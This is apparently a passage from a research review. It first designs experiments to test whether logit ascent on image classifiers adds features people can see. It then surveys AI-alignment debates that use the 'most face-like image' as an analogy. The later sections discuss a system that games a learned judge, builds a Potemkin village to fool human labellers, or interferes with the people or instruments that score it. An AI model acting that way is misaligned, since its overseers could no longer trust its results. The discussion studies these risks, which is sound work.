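Guesses pull both measured accuracies toward chance, and they matter most when accuracy is high. Suppose that 4.9% of the answers were guesses, the average rate in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, spread evenly over 16 buttons. Accuracy on the remaining answers would then be 78.5% before ascent and 88.0% after it, and $\Delta h$ would be 0.70 instead of 0.56. The same correction makes $\beta$ steeper, so correcting only one of $\Delta h$ and $\beta$ would give the wrong ratio.

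People's accuracy on easy photographs has little room to improve. A rise from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of 0.70 in log-odds, more than the gain from a rise from 75% to 84%. But an experiment would need about 4,700 answers on each kind of picture to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, compared with about 310 for the second. Experiments can avoid this ceiling by using hard photographs, showing pictures briefly, or asking people to choose between two examples.

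Uncertainty in any of the ratio's terms also makes the ratio uncertain. With about 1,980 answers per condition, as in the animal experiment, $\Delta h$ has a standard error of about 0.08 if the answers are independent. If the slope is known to within 10%, an $r$ of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.065. For a category such as teapots, where the score is only weakly related to people's judgements, the slope may be so close to zero that the ratio is meaningless. The experimenter should then report $\Delta h$ on its own.

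Ascent can also push the logit to values ordinary photographs rarely reach. Talbot and his co-authors sorted the unaltered photographs into ten groups by logit, and the highest group accounts for only 66 of roughly 4,850 answers. If a photograph's logit starts at 12 and rises by 10, the fitted line has almost no data near the final value of 22. A safer method is to stop ascent within the natural range and compare the altered picture with unaltered photographs that have the same final logit. If people do equally well on both, the gain helped them as much as an equal natural difference in logit would, regardless of the curve's shape.

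Differences between classes can also distort the slope. People may find frogs easier to recognise than rodents, and the network may give frogs higher logits for unrelated reasons. Giving each class its own starting level $\alpha$ removes this problem. Recalculating $r$ with the network's log-odds for the class would show whether the term common to all the logits affects the result.

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the rest of the gain is grain. Ascent may have added the right features, but in a form that helps people less than a closer view would, since a small change to the pixels can't bring a distant antelope closer. Only further comparisons can distinguish this case from exploitation.

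### Raising the budget in steps

Measuring at a single budget gives an average ratio, which can hide a change along the way. Suppose the first five units of logit gain add 0.50 to the human log-odds and the next five add 0.06. The total is again 0.56, and with a slope of 0.15 the overall $r$ is 0.37. But the ratio is 0.67 for the first half of the gain and 0.08 for the second, so ascent mostly helped people see the class over the first five units and mostly exploited the network after that.

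To find such a turning point, the experimenter can stop ascent when the logit has risen by fixed amounts, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and calculate $r$ for each step:

$$r_k=\frac{h_{k+1}-h_k}{\beta\,(m_{k+1}-m_k)}$$

Each viewer should see only one version of a photograph, because someone who has seen a clear copy of an antelope may recognise it in a fainter one. The experimenter should measure each logit on the saved picture that viewers see, since rounding and resizing can remove fine grain and lower the score. It also helps to include versions with a lowered logit. If people's answers get worse when the logit falls but no better when it rises, the original photographs may have been too easy to leave room for improvement.

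The steps should continue well past the point where people stop improving, in case ascent has added the right features too faintly to help. Small gains are not very informative, because even if $r$ is exactly 1, raising the logit by 1 raises accuracy only from 75% to about 77.7%. The largest steps will lie outside the natural range, so the direction of the human curve matters more there than the exact ratio.

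Finding no significant improvement does not establish exploitation, because a small experiment would often miss a real improvement. Fazlija and colleagues face the same problem when they ask whether viewers notice an alteration. They call an alteration imperceptible only if its average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, a tolerance they set in advance. An experimenter could likewise decide in advance to call a gain exploitation only if $r$ is reliably below 0.1. For a logit gain of 10 and a slope of 0.15, that means ruling out a rise as large as 75% to 77.7%. If people see none of the gain, the experiment would need about 3,000 answers on each kind of picture to have an 80% chance of ruling this out.

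### Controls

The ratio can be high or low for several reasons other than how much more the picture looks like the class. Each control below tests one of them.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Closest existing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same ℓ2 length | Any change of this size would affect people's answers | Gaziv and colleagues |
| The same change, flipped or mirrored | The amount and texture of the change matter, not where it falls | Elsayed and colleagues; Veerabadran and colleagues |
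| Ascent towards another class | The change makes everything in the picture clearer | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| Contrast and sharpness matched to the altered picture | The picture is only crisper | Talbot and colleagues, with ordinary enhancement |
| Held-out judges trained in different ways | The score rose for reasons specific to one network or one kind of training | Gaziv and colleagues, with a twin network |
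| Free naming | The list of answers gives the class away | Dujmović and colleagues, who asked viewers to name fooling images |
| Long viewing | The change helps only in a brief glimpse | Gaziv and colleagues, up to 800 milliseconds |
| Teaching, then a test on unaltered pictures | People respond to an artificial marker that the class lacks | Talbot and colleagues |
| Budgets past saturation | The right features are present but too faint | Talbot and colleagues, up to a budget of 20 |

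Raising the "teapot" logit of a dog photograph should also help people see the dog if ascent only makes pictures clearer, but should help less or make the dog harder to see if ascent adds features of the chosen class. A flipped change moves contrast off the dog as well as breaking up any doglike pattern, so it is a weaker test on its own and needs the matched-contrast control. Ascent tends to change the middle of a picture most, so contrast should be matched region by region, not just across the whole picture.

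If people name images in their own words, the experimenter must decide in advance which answers count, such as "puppy" and "beagle" for a dog. Free naming can also reveal changes that a set of buttons would hide, such as an added animal when someone describes "two antelopes" in a photograph that originally had one. People will name most photographs correctly if they can look for as long as they like, so the long-viewing test should ask which picture is the better example of the class.

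Held-out judges can have a ratio of their own. On unaltered photographs, the experimenter measures how much a judge's logit rises for each unit of the guide network's logit, and calls this slope $\beta_J$. After ascent, the ratio for the judge is

$$r_J=\frac{\Delta m_J}{\beta_J\,\Delta m}$$

where $\Delta m_J$ is the rise in the judge's logit. This puts networks and people on a comparable scale. If a twin of the guide has a ratio of 0.9, a network trained without labels has 0.4 and people have 0.4, the network trained without labels is the better substitute for people on those pictures. (A network trained without labels needs a simple classifier fitted on top before it has a logit.) If people have a ratio near zero and both judges have high ones, the judges share features with the guide that people don't use.

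### The pattern each explanation predicts

No single measurement can tell whether a logit gain came from visible features, non-robust features or a bug.

| Measurement | Features people see | Non-robust features | A bug in the guide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ for people, within the natural range | Well above 0, up to about 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| $r$ for people as the budget grows | Stays positive, then falls far from real photographs | Stays near 0, or falls below it if grain hides the object | The same |
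| $r_J$ for a twin of the guide | High | High | Near 0 |
| $r_J$ for a network trained by another method | High | Usually lower | Near 0 |
| Flipping the change | Removes most of the benefit to people | No benefit to remove | No benefit to remove |
| Teaching people with the altered pictures | Better on unaltered pictures | No better | No better |
| Training a fresh network on the changes, as in the relabelling experiments | Learns to recognise real photographs | Learns to recognise real photographs | Learns almost nothing about them |

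The experiment gives clear answers only if one explanation dominates, but several will probably apply to a real run of ascent. The stepwise ratios can help separate them. If the ratio for people falls while the twin's stays high, ascent has probably moved on to features that the two networks share but people don't see. If both ratios fall together, the later gain is more likely to come from bugs. Results from a network trained by another method are harder to interpret, because it may lack a feature that people use. Controversial stimuli would help choose between two judges that disagree.

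Some combinations of results would rule out all three simple explanations. For example, people might name the animal more often from the altered pictures but do no better on unaltered ones after training. That would suggest ascent had added something recognisable but exaggerated, like the smooth moles that appeared when skin photographs were enhanced at large budgets. Typicality choices could reveal the problem earlier, if people found a picture easier to name but judged it a worse example of its class.

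### Which parts already exist

Talbot and his co-authors have run the largest part of this design, from predicting accuracy on unaltered photographs to teaching people with altered ones. They also found a small dose-response result among their shuffled-order learners, who chose the right label significantly more often when the enhancement was stronger, for both moths and skin lesions. These people were still learning the task, and the comparison included no unaltered pictures.

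Other groups have run most of the remaining controls, but on different pictures. Gaziv et al. altered each picture away from its own class, and Veerabadran et al. used standard guides. No single one of these experiments measured the natural slope, raised the correct logit with a robust guide, and applied the flipped, other-class and differently trained controls to the same pictures.

A first estimate of $r$ may not need new viewers. Talbot and his co-authors have released their code for image processing and statistical analysis. The calculation needs only the recorded answers and the guide network's logit for each picture that people saw. The estimate would replace the illustrative slope and logit gain with measured values at budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and show whether $r$ began to fall before people's accuracy levelled off.

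## The most face-like image as an argument about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One approach is to train a network on people's judgements of outcomes, then have a more capable system search for plans that the network scores highly. Whether this works depends on what the highest-scoring plans are like. Nobody can check that directly yet, so AI safety writers have argued instead about whether the images a classifier scores highest as cats or faces look like cats or faces to people.

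### The perfect cat

In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published a post asking how complex and fragile human values are. A commenter replied with a hopeful argument based on Goodhart's law. Adversarial examples show that a network's concept of a cat sometimes differs wildly from people's, but someone had to search for those examples. The commenter argued that an AI optimising the world for a slightly wrong concept of the good has no adversary, so its situation is closer to extremal Goodhart and it might never encounter such cases. The commenter suggested testing this by finding the image that a cat classifier scores highest. If that image looks like a cat to people, then by analogy the world that a learned model of values scores highest might be good too.

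The commenter suspected that the answer was no, and quoted a warning that plain optimisation produces noise. Salvatore and colleagues altered noise images until a classifier confidently labelled them as cats. Their result supports the warning for standard networks, and shows that optimisation can produce an image wrongly classified as a cat even when nobody intends to fool the classifier. Robust networks are more encouraging, since ascent on their class scores often produces recognisable animals. But ascent isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring image, so neither result settles what the highest-scoring cat image looks like.

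### Faces with nothing missing

Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. Part of that argument is that values are fragile, so leaving out one element could ruin the result. Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a powerful agent that values experience but has nothing like boredom, and therefore fills the universe with copies of a single optimal experience.

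Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face. Yet networks that learn to draw faces don't leave out the nose.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he agreed an AI can work out what a face is, but thought the most face-like thing it could come up with would not look much like a human face.

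The dispute that followed was partly about what the original worry had been. Bill Hibbard had proposed that an AI could learn what happiness is from smiling faces, voices and body language, and then pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Some readers think he meant that the AI would fail to learn the difference between a smile and happiness, in which case image generators are evidence against him. Others say his point was always that the AI would understand the difference but pursue smiles anyway. Image generators are little evidence either way on that claim, since they show that a network can learn a concept, not that anyone can make a system pursue it.

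### Sampling a face or maximising a score

Several commenters objected that Soares had chosen the wrong test. Image generators sample from the range of faces they have learned, rather than searching for the picture with the highest face score. One commenter thought the natural meaning of "most face-like" was the generator's most probable face. The commenter set all the random inputs of StyleGAN2, a face generator, to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary human face.

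The two sides were therefore talking about different pictures:

| Meaning of "most face-like" | How to look for it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A typical face | Sample from a generator | An ordinary face |
| The most probable face | Set the generator's random inputs to their most probable values (an approximation) | An ordinary face, in the one example |
| The face with the highest score | Run ascent on a classifier | Grain from a standard network, recognisable features from a robust one |

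The first two can also differ. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. But that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has about ten tails. The StyleGAN2 picture only roughly approximates the most probable face, because the most probable input to a generator needn't produce the most probable picture.

Soares's defenders replied that probability was irrelevant. One of them wrote that the most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated if we correct for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay has to be able to recognise excellence, and a system that searches for good outcomes has to be able to recognise them. Such a system needs a function to score possible futures and choose among them. The function therefore has to stay accurate on whatever futures the search finds, whereas a face generator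 only has to produce faces like those it was trained on.

That correctly describes what each piece of evidence covers, but the two abilities aren't wholly separate. The success of generative classifiers in Golan and colleagues' tests suggests that learning to imitate a class can help in judging it.

StyleGAN2 learned to generate pictures by competing with a second network, the *discriminator*, which learned to distinguish them from real photographs. One commenter then predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the faces would become strange and inhuman. A similar problem could arise in reinforcement learning, where one network often chooses actions and another scores them. Once people stop supplying labels, the scoring network stops improving, and the network choosing actions can learn to exploit its errors.

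The other side answered that developers can keep retraining the judge alongside the generator instead of freezing it. That works for faces because developers can keep using real photographs as correct examples. They have no such examples for plans more ambitious than anything people have tried, so somebody would have to evaluate those plans correctly before the judge could learn from them.

### Staying close to familiar examples

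A middle position is to optimise while staying close to a prior. One commenter proposed that an AI could plan the way guided diffusion models draw, with one network generating realistic plans and another steering towards good ones. A critic agreed that this keeps pictures natural, but objected that it sacrifices quality for typicality. This matters little for faces, which are common in photographs, but could be a serious problem for plans. A good future may look very strange by today's standards, and a system held close to familiar plans couldn't reach it.

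The critic also predicted that it would be very fiddly or impossible to get good faces by using a face classifier to guide a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those containing faces. The critic expected most attempts to look nightmarish.

The distribution that guidance roughly aims at, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$, shows why this is plausible. Suppose the face-free generator is a million times more likely to draw some face-like oddity than a proper face. If the classifier gives both the same score, the oddity stays a million times more likely at any guidance strength $s$. If the classifier gives the proper face a probability of 0.999 and the oddity 0.99, the two become equally likely only at

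$$s=\frac{\log 10^6}{\log(0.999/0.99)}\approx 1{,}500$$

At that strength, any other picture with a slightly higher score would gain even more. Success therefore depends on whether the classifier scores proper faces clearly higher than odd images. A robust classifier might do better than the critic expected, because gradient ascent on a robust network's score can turn noise into recognisable animals without a generator.

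The proposal's defender replied that the planning network could learn from simulated futures as well as human plans, including the simulated results of its own plans, and so come to propose things people would never think of. But a prior learned this way gives less protection, because it keeps plans physically realistic without keeping them close to anything people have done before. Even a prior learned from people doesn't exclude every dangerous plan. Another participant pointed out that a person might well try to build a powerful maximising AI.

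The defender also thought that the grotesque face misrepresented how such a system would fail. If the judge is too weak, a guided planner asked for a happy person would produce something more like a realistic picture of a corpse. This correction is useful but not reassuring, since a prior can rule out only unrealistic results and the judge must rule out realistic bad ones.

### Ironing out the squiggles

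Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in 2018 about whether a learned model could still give correct answers on inputs found by a powerful search. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from that exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning inputs that look normal compared with the training data but that the network gets wrong. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive method that avoided them by the time people were trying to build human-level AI. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

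Davis uses an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues to show how a squiggle can go unnoticed in a network with excellent accuracy. They trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes the boundary lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, although random testing had found none. A person who noticed that every point lay at one of two distances from the centre would have known the exact rule.

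Even so, Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of about 4 turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop, which also changes what people see. He also cites the animal pictures of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive training can remove the squiggles.

The clue is real, but both examples start from a real picture and search for the smallest change that alters its class. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues found by searching for disagreements are closer to what Yudkowsky described, since they came from a generator trained on ordinary photographs. On those pictures, even robust classifiers that weren't used in the search matched people less often than people matched one another. On the other side, a commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* mentions a vision network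 with 22 billion parameters that relies on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. That fits the idea that larger networks see more as people do, although it doesn't show that a search designed to exploit the network would fail.

Another commenter asked how anyone would apply adversarial training to values. The trainer has to specify which changes an attacker may make and what the right answer is after each one. For photographs, the trainer assumes that a slightly changed picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. This assumption fails for plans, because a tiny change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. The trainer would have to ask people about each new case, which is slow, and people's own judgement may have weaknesses that a search could find.

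### Vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort drew the analogy more broadly in 2024. In vision, he argued, people try to pass on an ability they can't put into words by giving a machine examples, and this works extremely well on average. The remaining failures are rare enough that one almost never turns up by chance, but there are so many that a deliberate search finds them easily. For example, a change that people barely notice can switch a network from classifying a picture as a tortoise with 80% confidence to classifying it as a tank with 99.999% confidence. Fort expects a learned version of human values to have the same kind of flaw, and concludes that evaluators have to attack the system as well as test it on a fixed set of examples.

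He is scornful of adversarial training, which he compares to patching a chatbot each time a user gets round its safeguards. The comparison understates what the method does. Gaziv and colleagues trained their robust networks against changes of at most 10, yet raising a class score with changes of up to 30 still added features that people recognised, so the training had done more than fix the particular failures it covered. Fort offered his own defence as an alternative needing less computation, but most of its reported robustness disappeared when other researchers re-tested it.

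Fort also claims that researchers will have to solve adversarial attacks on vision on the way to solving alignment, but this doesn't follow from the resemblance. Alignment might not require a vision system that nobody can fool if developers limit how hard a system optimises against its judge, and one participant in the 2022 debate doubted that it requires supervision that can withstand an adversary of unlimited ability. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if a method fails on cats and dogs, where people can check the answer at a glance, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions.

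### Who knows the right answer?

People recognise faces far better than they recognise good outcomes. Someone in the 2022 debate objected that people make mistakes about faces too, but added that agreement matters more, and that people agree about faces much more than about good futures. If nearly everyone who looks carefully at a picture sees a face, there is little left for them to be wrong about. But an outcome can look wonderful to everyone who inspects it and still be awful, because they can't see something important.

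Soares's defenders made this point by imagining a perfect judge consisting of human labellers rather than a network. A system that optimised for their approval could still build a *Potemkin village*, a false front that looks good only to inspectors. Giving it a difficult task would be safe only if fooling the labellers were at least as hard as doing the task. Cat pictures can't test this because the experiments with viewers use people's answers as the standard, so a picture that everyone calls a cat counts as a success by definition.

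It also isn't clear what Soares's test would show if someone applied it to a person. One commenter guessed that an image optimised to excite the face-detecting parts of a particular person's brain would look disturbing too, and another suggested that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may be a mild example. If so, a strange maximum doesn't prove that a network has learned the wrong concept. It may only show that recognising a thing is different from knowing what its most extreme version should look like. In that case, maximising human judgement would also be risky.

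### A classifier is not an agent

A classifier has no goals, and somebody else has to run the ascent on its score. Soares anticipated this objection in the same reply, granting that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but saying they won't matter. Grace begins her outline of the case for AI risk with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, and lists the usual reasons, such as the economic value of systems that pursue goals. How much the most face-like image matters depends heavily on that claim. The ordinary faces that generators draw are a better guide if advanced systems mostly imitate, while Soares's example is a better guide if they choose actions because a learned model scores the results highly.

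An agent would also search differently from someone altering a photograph. Logit ascent can adjust every colour value separately, using the classifier's exact gradient, and Fort's results with coarser patterns suggest that much of the grain comes from that freedom. An agent acting in the world can't adjust every detail independently, so it might have fewer ways to exploit its judge invisibly. But the evolved fooling images needed no gradient, and an agent could also interfere with the people or instruments that supply the score, which altering a photograph doesn't allow.
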